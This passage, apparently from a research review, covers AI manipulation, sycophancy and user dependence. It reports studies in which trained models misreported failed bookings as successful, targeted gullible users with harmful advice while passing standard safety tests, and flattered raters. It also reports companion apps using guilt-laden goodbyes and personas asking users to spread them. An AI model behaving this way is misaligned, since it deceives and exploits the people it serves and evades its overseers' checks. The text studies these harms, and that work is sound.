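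A short horizon solves the problem in the ratings example, but not in every case. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later, so a recommender avoids it only if it plans more than one step ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But they also proved that a long enough horizon makes influence the best policy in simple cases where one action permanently changes a person's standard and the change raises the long-run average rating. The ratings example meets this condition if the change is permanent, since 0.9 exceeds 0.6.

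Ordinary chatbot training seems closest to judging a system by the standards people hold after it has influenced them, because raters assess a reply after reading it. The reply can therefore affect its own rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts, even without a plan spanning several days.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Developers may also think they have built a short-sighted system when they have not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguished having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is hidden if the system would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A news recommender scores better when its readers have predictable tastes, so it has an incentive to make their tastes predictable. The incentive stays hidden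 if training never exposes the recommender to the later effects of its choices.

The simplest reinforcement learning test was a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A learner trained only on the present reward should defect every time, and learners trained in the basic way did. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means the learner is giving up present reward to improve its own future conditions.

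The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners now often cooperated, even though each still trained only on the present reward. Those that happened to cooperate had better conditions, so they scored higher and were copied more often. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further, though only among learners that were more than about 60% accurate.

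Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This brought behaviour close to normal in the simple games but did not work well in the recommender.

Companies run a similar selection process when they choose between versions of a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used reinforcement learning on one reply at a time, but judged each new version by how much people used it over a week. In the ratings example, flattery scores higher over a week, by 5.9 to 4.2. The paper does not report whether the chatbots changed users' tastes, so the similarity is only in the set-up. Still, training on single replies does not guarantee a short-sighted system if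 developers then choose between versions by their results over a longer period.

### Giving no credit for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed letting a system plan ahead while giving it no credit for changing the person. Designers first mark a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as delicate if they can't easily say what they want for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. In the ratings example, every flattering reply would score 0.5, the rating an unchanged user would give. Ten days of flattery would then earn 5.0, compared with 6.0 for candour.

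The paper illustrates this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The corrected agent scores the short path as though the person were still there, which gives it no value, so it takes the long path. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path, because the method removes only the incentive to push the person.

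The method does not prevent influence that happens as a side effect. In the recommender simulation, it slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be bad. For example, if the articles someone finds most interesting also radicalise them, a recommender would radicalise them even with no incentive to change their politics.

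The proposal is also hard to put into practice. Designers need a causal model of how the system affects the person, a way to observe beliefs, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Experiments generally cannot provide that estimate beyond a single step, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also decide which beliefs count as delicate, which is a moral choice. Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with others that judge a system's influence by how the person would have developed without it. It therefore shares their drawback, which is serious for a tutor or a therapy chatbot because such systems are meant to change people for the better.

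### Models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model behaved well in almost all respects at the start, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence when simulated users wanted support for them. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip, because users tended to rate it lower for admitting the error.

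The researchers then made only some users open to manipulation and gave them backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or over-dependence. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the backgrounds did not describe the users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, presumably because few test questions resembled the targeted users' messages.

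Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, reduced the harm only slightly, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

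These results date from 2024 and come from small models. The simulated users were designed to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows how a model changes when trained on such ratings but doesn't measure how common they are. It also didn't test long-term planning, because training on conversations longer than one or two steps was too unstable.

Later work supports the general finding. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Misleading or harmful content became more common on every measure for both models, except that Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The increases were often large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. In the largest, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Human judges preferred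 the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so some of the gain in appeal carried over to real people.

A model can also become more sycophantic without changing its users at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward and β is how hard developers push for reward. Suppose that a model originally endorses a user's false belief in 20% of replies and corrects it in 80%. If endorsements have an average weight of 1.5 and corrections 1.0, the new share of endorsements is:

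(0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0) ≈ 27%

Training increases sycophancy exactly when responses that endorse a user's false belief have a higher average weight than responses that don't. It therefore magnifies any bias towards agreement that the raters passed on to the reward. If a model almost never endorses false beliefs before training, there is little to magnify. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this bias shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

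### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

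Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it largely because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also been used as a training signal, so relying on it to decide whether to release the update introduced the same bias again.

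By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if they come to like it, as in the ratings example, training for long-term satisfaction would reward flattery even more. Sharma and colleagues found that users rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly, which is a reason to take this possibility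 seriously.

### Owners' instructions and revenue

An owner can change what a chatbot promotes without retraining it, by editing its standing instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this breached its policies, so it apparently hadn't chosen to spread the message. But anyone who can edit a chatbot's instructions, with or without permission, can change what it tells many people at once.

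An AI system may steer people because it was instructed to, as when researchers told chatbots to campaign for Harris or Trump. How far it goes depends on the model as well as the instruction. In one task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), models rated a candidate they were affiliated with alongside rivals of similar quality. Given a permissive prompt, Gemini gave its own candidate 20 out of 20 on every criterion and the rivals 0. Its behavior was almost always either normal or extreme, and no other model scored near the top of the manipulation measure on this task. Testing a model under ordinary instructions may therefore reveal little about how it will act once its owner changes them.

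Owners can also profit from an AI system's influence without telling it to steer people. A chatbot funded by advertising earns more when people spend longer with it and when they buy what advertisers sell. If the company behind Plan A paid for the recommendation in the savings example, the user could not tell from the reply. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns someone's values and weaknesses could gradually shift their preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve their wishes. This is a prediction, and personal information added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. However, those experiments involved single conversations, and the warning concerns prolonged contact.

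Subscriptions and usage fees create a milder version of the same pressure. *Position* (2026) argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals favour smooth, agreeable conversations. Companies rarely measure how users fare later, and those outcomes are hard to use as training signals.

Meta, for example, has optimised its social chatbots for engagement. Human annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models learned to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and Nie and colleagues used these predictions to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the chatbots and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Across all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone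 rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became rarer.

One version scored unusually well on the reward model trained on users' conversations and used far more emojis, but it reduced activity among active users by 2.9%. People can evidently tire of crude attempts to please them, and engagement figures will show this. Those figures would not reveal influence that people enjoy or give in to, such as the emotional pressure some companion apps apply when a user says goodbye. Nie and colleagues list quality measures for tone, formatting, refusals and following instructions, but none for whether people were better off for chatting more.

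Better commercial incentives would not settle which of a user's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a developer who cared only about users' welfare would have to make that choice.

### Tasks that depend on people

An agent can have reason to influence people even if nobody rates its replies and its owner has never mentioned persuasion. A causal influence diagram shows why. Suppose an agent has to book a venue and needs its user to approve the deposit:

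message → user's approval → venue booked

If an AI agent needs a person's approval to book a venue, anything that secures the approval helps it succeed, whether that is an accurate description of the venue or a false claim that another customer is about to take it. The same is true when an agent needs a freelancer to accept a job or an administrator to grant access to a computer system.

The diagram does not show which method the agent will use. In the bargaining task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, models could put any value on something, and under permissive prompts the stated values reached a trillion. GPT-5.5 scored at least 0.80 on the manipulation measure in 29% of bargaining conditions but in none of the conditions where it rated candidates. How much a model manipulates therefore depends partly on what the task lets it say. Because the prompts were permissive, these results don't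 show how often an agent would mislead people on its own initiative.

Path-specific training would be a poor fit for the agent booking the venue. If designers marked the user's approval as delicate, the agent would gain nothing from asking for it, even honestly. The designers want the agent to give the user accurate reasons and accept a refusal, but an accurate reason and a false deadline share the same arrow in the diagram.

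## How do dependence on an AI system and loyalty to it arise?

Dependence on an AI system seems to develop because the system offers easy relief at any hour. It is warm and agreeable, and over time the user tells it more and may turn to other people less. Experiments have found that warmth makes people more attached, talking about emotional matters makes them rely on the system more, and agreement makes them more eager to return. A system's memory has shown little effect so far, and the evidence that chatbots displace friends and hobbies comes mostly from correlations and personal accounts. Researchers know much less about loyalty. It probably depends more on believing the system is someone to be loyal to than on needing it.

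Many people already use AI in ways that could lead to dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before running the trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

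### Constant availability

A chatbot answers at once, even when a friend would be asleep, busy or tired of the subject. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that people become addicted because they can easily get exactly what they want by typing a sentence. The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. In 125 of these, the writer was absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Another 86 described an emotional bond with a chatbot, and 13 described being unable to stop asking it questions.

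Psychologists who study addictive behaviour say a habit can sustain itself by bringing pleasure or by relieving something unpleasant, such as boredom or loneliness. A chatbot can do both at any hour. One person liked the endless compliments and having "someone there for me 24/7".

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Preoccupation with the chatbot was the most common (55%), followed by conflict with work, study or other parts of life (32%). In 23% the writer had failed to cut back, and in 19% the writer felt bad when unable to use the chatbot. The last two symptoms come closest to dependence because they concern what happens when use stops. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

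Shen and colleagues looked for people who already thought they had a problem, so these percentages cannot show how common dependence is. Counts from ordinary conversations with Claude are a better guide to that. The evidence that availability matters also comes from what users say about themselves. Neither of the two large four-week trials compared a chatbot that is always available with one available only at certain hours.

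### Warmth

Warmth has the best experimental support. Kirk and colleagues controlled it with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. They built a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added it to the activity of Llama 3.1 70B at different strengths:

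*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the vector and λ is its strength. At λ = 1 the model was warm and personal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Adjusting λ gives finer control than a written instruction, and participants cannot easily override its effect through conversation.

The 2,028 participants each talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose the strength of the vector, whether the conversations were about emotional or political topics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later. The table shows how much higher participants with warm models (λ above 0) scored than those with cold ones (λ below 0).

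| Outcome | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance on the model for advice and information | 2.7 |

Over time, warmth appealed less to participants, but they remained attached. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, a pattern known from research on drugs and gambling.

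Averages could hide a few strong reactions, so the researchers also looked at individuals. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked with a warm model instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, there was one extra person for every 11. The pattern is a warning sign at most, since it is based on comparing trends in a person's ratings and does not show that anyone struggled to cope.

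Participants' behaviour gave a less clear result than their ratings. At the end of the study, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in a separate study where people talked with the model only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. But many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model, and goodbye rates did not differ overall between warm and cold models.

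Attachment peaked when warmth was set to a moderate strength of about 0.5, and the warmest model put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were warmer than the previous year's. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level that produced the most attachment in the trial.

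### Memory of the user

In the trial, a model's access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it or on their wellbeing, and little effect on attachment. Participants saw models with access as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. They noticed the difference in memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 for models with access and 33 for those without.

Warmth may make a model seem to remember earlier chats. Among participants whose model had no access to those chats, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold model rated theirs. Four weeks of short chats also give a model little to remember. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years would lose much more if its memory disappeared, but no trial has run long enough to test that.

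### Agreement

People are more willing to go back to a chatbot that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots do this. They gave 11 models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

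In the most realistic of the three experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Compared with the other group, people who talked with the agreeing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

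The paper's title says that sycophancy promotes dependence, but a stated wish to return after one conversation is weaker than dependence, since people also go back to a good doctor. The other chatbot was told to disapprove, so some of the 13% difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that scolded them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

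A friendly tone does not seem to explain why an AI's agreement influences people. In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a reply in either a friendly or a machine-like style. The style made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to apologise. In a third experiment, participants trusted a reply less when told it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

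Agreement might also increase dependence indirectly. Agreeing replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, and people who read them were less inclined to apologise. Someone who patches up fewer quarrels could end up with fewer people to turn to, which would make the chatbot more valuable to them. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants long enough to see whether this happens.

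### Disclosure of private matters

Some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study explained that nothing they say can hurt or disappoint an AI. Others used a chatbot as a free therapist, and one said it helped them seek medical care.

Confiding in a model seems to make people use it more as an adviser. In the British trial, participants who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, about three times the effect of warmth. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. From the first week to the fourth, the gap in reliance grew from 7 points to 10, and the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9. This fits a cycle in which people who confide more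 get more useful replies and then confide even more, though the trial did not test this.

A second trial suggests the opposite. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to free conversation, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal one. People given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics.

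The two trials measured different things. Fang and colleagues' scale covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it, which are closer to dependence than taking its advice is. Their comparison group could also choose to talk about personal matters, whereas the British trial's comparison group discussed politics.

Another problem is that Fang and colleagues adjusted their results for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned topic affected. People averaged 6.0 minutes a day in free conversation and 5.1 on personal topics. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a randomised comparison. The trials therefore give good evidence that emotional conversations lead people to consult a chatbot more, but do not settle whether these conversations make people need it.

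### Displacement and self-selection

Dependence becomes more serious when a chatbot replaces other sources of help and enjoyment. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed 318 posts by teenagers about their overuse of Character.AI, an app for talking with simulated characters. About 13% said they put the app before everything else, including responsibilities, friends and looking after themselves. Another 5% said they had given up hobbies for it.

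Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trial. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end (regression coefficient 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05). They also scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). These coefficients are adjusted for each person's score at the start. Most participants were not very dependent, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5.

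These correlations don't show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who are having a hard time may talk to a chatbot more. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individuals ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

Accounting for starting scores does not fully solve this. Suppose that 100 people begin a study equally lonely, at 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 4, and that the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness. In the second week, 20 of them go through a breakup. They start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and finish the study at 2.8. The other 80 talk to it for five minutes a day and stay at 2.2. The heavy users end up 0.6 points lonelier than the light users because of the breakups.

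The studies contain signs of self-selection. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who had used companion apps before were more dependent at the end. In 22 of Shen and colleagues' Reddit entries, writers absorbed in roleplay mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One had struggled with it long before downloading Character.AI, which then made it far more intense. That case suggests that self-selection and harm can occur together. Similarly, lonely people may turn to a chatbot, and using it heavily may then keep them lonely.

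Randomised trials can separate the two explanations, and so far they have not shown displacement. Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones (0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This makes a large effect of warmth unlikely for people who chat for 5 to 10 minutes a day, but it is weak evidence about a teenager who chats all evening. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the changes.

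### Discouraging people from leaving

Some companion apps make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

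The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. In three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be needy will plead when the user leaves. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study fell in love with a recommended Character.AI character called "Clingy GF".

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

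| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| A complaint that it had not had an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

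The hint kept people talking by arousing their curiosity, while other replies led people to write back partly in anger. Guilt had no measurable effect, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Many participants were just being polite. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people repeated that they were leaving in about 75% and replied courteously in 43%.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to need an existing bond. When 1,137 people read the replies in an imagined app, the plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove its most effective tactic.

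An extra minute of chat is much less than dependence, and nobody has tested what happens when people get such replies every night. The replies might have the most effect on people who are trying to use chatbots less. In 2025, Character.AI warned users on its account deletion page that they would lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories.

### Addiction, attachment and benefits

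Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to addiction. A 2026 review of 12 studies concluded that research had shown neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction to them. Shen and colleagues cite other critics who see too little evidence that chatbot use harms people or stops them functioning. Their own study only partly addresses this criticism. According to Cohen's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, the posts they studied described disrupted sleep, work, school and relationships, but no clinician assessed the people who wrote them.

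Clinicians diagnosing gaming disorder under the World Health Organization's criteria look for impaired control, a growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite harm, typically over 12 months. A Reddit post about AI use can describe all three patterns but can't establish how long they lasted or how severe they were. It is also hard to tell a disorder from a hobby that someone feels guilty about.

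Attachment in the strict psychological sense is similarly hard to prove, since it normally involves turning to a particular figure for safety and being distressed by separation. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness when a short conversation ended. Their findings support attachment in the everyday sense of an emotional bond, but not the claim that a chatbot can fill the role of a parent or partner.

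Companions also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research as showing that AI companions reduce loneliness, mainly by making users feel heard. That research included 314 people who talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. In the British trial, people felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking with a warm model than after talking with a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month.

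Lasting benefits are less certain. After four weeks, people who talked to warm models were no better off in mood, anxiety or loneliness than people who talked to cold ones. Those who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). But compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was better off, so the emotional conversations may not have done harm. This comparison is only suggestive, because people had not been randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them.

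Short-term relief and dependence may be connected. A conversation that eases loneliness for an evening is worth having, but it also gives the person a reason to come back the next evening instead of phoning someone. Evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness is therefore not evidence against dependence. The important measure is whether people have more or less contact with others after months of use, which a one-week study cannot show.

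### How loyalty differs from dependence

Dependence on an AI system is about what a person would lose without it, and loyalty is about what they would do for it. The Reddit user who valued AI because it cannot be hurt might be highly dependent, but had no reason to protect it. Another user might campaign for a chatbot out of loyalty even though they could manage well without it.

Loyalty to an AI system seems to require seeing it as someone who can benefit from that loyalty. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of using a warm model moved people 14 points towards seeing it as a friend instead of a tool. It also made them 11 points more likely to say AI seems conscious, and 5 points more likely to believe AI really is conscious or has feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that last belief. Most participants still did not believe AI is conscious, and the researchers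 did not ask participants whether they would defend the model or give anything up for it.

People can act considerately towards a chatbot without any such belief. After 15 minutes with De Freitas and colleagues' companion, some participants reassured it that they would be back or told it to take care of itself. One offered to talk again after eight that evening. They were probably just being polite, but this shows that people will make a small effort for software they have just started using.

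### Personas that users spread

Adele Lopez describes striking cases of loyalty to chatbots in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious persona. She calls these characters Spiral Personas because they often wrote about spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity among AIs.

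In the typical case, someone began talking to ChatGPT a great deal in April 2025 and came to believe that a persona had emerged. By May they were introducing it on Reddit, often with a manifesto it had written, and posting less about their earlier interests. They then took on a project with it. Some shared "seeds", prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it later. Many set up forums, chat groups or websites, and some campaigned for AI rights. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing written by a human.

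Moderators on ordinary forums quickly removed these people's posts, which did little to discourage them and often led them to start their own forums. Lopez considers many cases harmless and says that outcomes ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. But she judges most of the relationships harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs.

Lopez's account is one observer's collection of cases. It is good evidence that some people promoted AI personas and organised around them, since their posts were public. It cannot show how common this was, because nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations and posted nothing. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group she cannot establish who is at risk. The month-by-month sequence is partly a storytelling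 device, since she notes that the stages varied in timing and order.

The cause is uncertain. Lopez links most cases to GPT-4o and thinks an update on 27 March 2025 set off the surge, since the cases multiplied before the more notorious update of late April. Users credited ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, but OpenAI announced that feature on 10 April, after the surge had begun. People were also copying seeds from one another, so a trend could have spread on Reddit without any change in the model.

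Lopez compares the personas to parasites and points out that a parasite need not intend anything. This suggests how the personas could spread without the model planning it. Chatbots produce many different personas, partly by imitating stories and partly by going along with what users seem to want. Some happen to ask users to share them. Those personas reach more people, who pass them on, while the others disappear when the conversation ends.

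Small differences in how often people share a persona are enough for this to work. Suppose 100 people have a persona that asks to be shared, and each passes it on to an average of 1.2 new people, who do the same. The tenth round would add about 620 new users. If a persona that didn't ask to be shared also started with 100 people but was passed on to an average of only 0.8, its tenth round would add about 11. Someone looking through Reddit afterwards would find mostly the first kind and might conclude that AI personas want to spread. Lopez could find only personas that people had posted about, so her sample would consist mostly of ones that ask to be shared even if these were very rare overall.

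Some of Lopez's observations support this explanation. A few personas opposed the spiral ideas, apparently mirroring their users' opinions. When she tried some of the seeds, about half produced a persona of the same kind, so a short piece of text can carry much of the pattern from one person to another. But she also argues that the persona is an agent in its own right with interests it really cares about. Her evidence is largely that personas keep returning to the same themes, even when talking to each other, but models trained on similar text could do that without caring about anything.

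*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, points out that comparisons of AI personas to parasites have mostly been descriptive, and draws predictions from the comparison. One is that requests to be shared should be much more common among personas found on Reddit than in a random sample of chatbot conversations. If they were equally common in both, selection by users could not explain them, and the model's training would be the likelier cause.

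The comparison with parasites also leaves out the users' reasons. Someone who believes that a persona is conscious and at risk of deletion may spread its messages to help what they see as a being in need. The belief may be mistaken, but acting on it is closer to altruism than to addiction, and advice to spend less time online would not address that belief. These users can also keep a persona in use after its developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Lopez found that users often moved personas to other companies' chatbots, frequently at the persona's suggestion.

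## How often do people hand their judgement to an AI system?

Most conversations with a chatbot carry little risk to the user's judgement. In the largest study so far, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. The risk was much higher in personal matters, where about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A language model graded the conversations, and the figures measure potential rather than actual harm.

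### The forest example

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. "Situationally" means within the person's circumstances. A prisoner, for example, has little freedom but may still understand his position and act on what he cares about.

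The paper's main example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, it distorts her view of reality. If she knows the facts but the chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, to put economic needs ahead of the forest she values, it distorts her value judgement. Even if she knows the facts and keeps her values, she might run short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment. Her action is distorted if the comment misstates her position. A chatbot could also push her the other way on the facts or the values.

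Losing a skill is not in itself disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a GPS device still gets where they want to go. The woman with the misleading comment was disempowered even though she could have written her own. Situational disempowerment is therefore different from dependence. It is also narrower than gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over whole institutions as AI takes over the work.

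The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses that power.

They also looked for four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely:

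- authority projection, in which the user treats the AI's judgement as superior to their own
- attachment to the AI
- reliance and dependency, in which the user needs the AI to get through daily life
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a bereavement or social isolation

### Screening and grading

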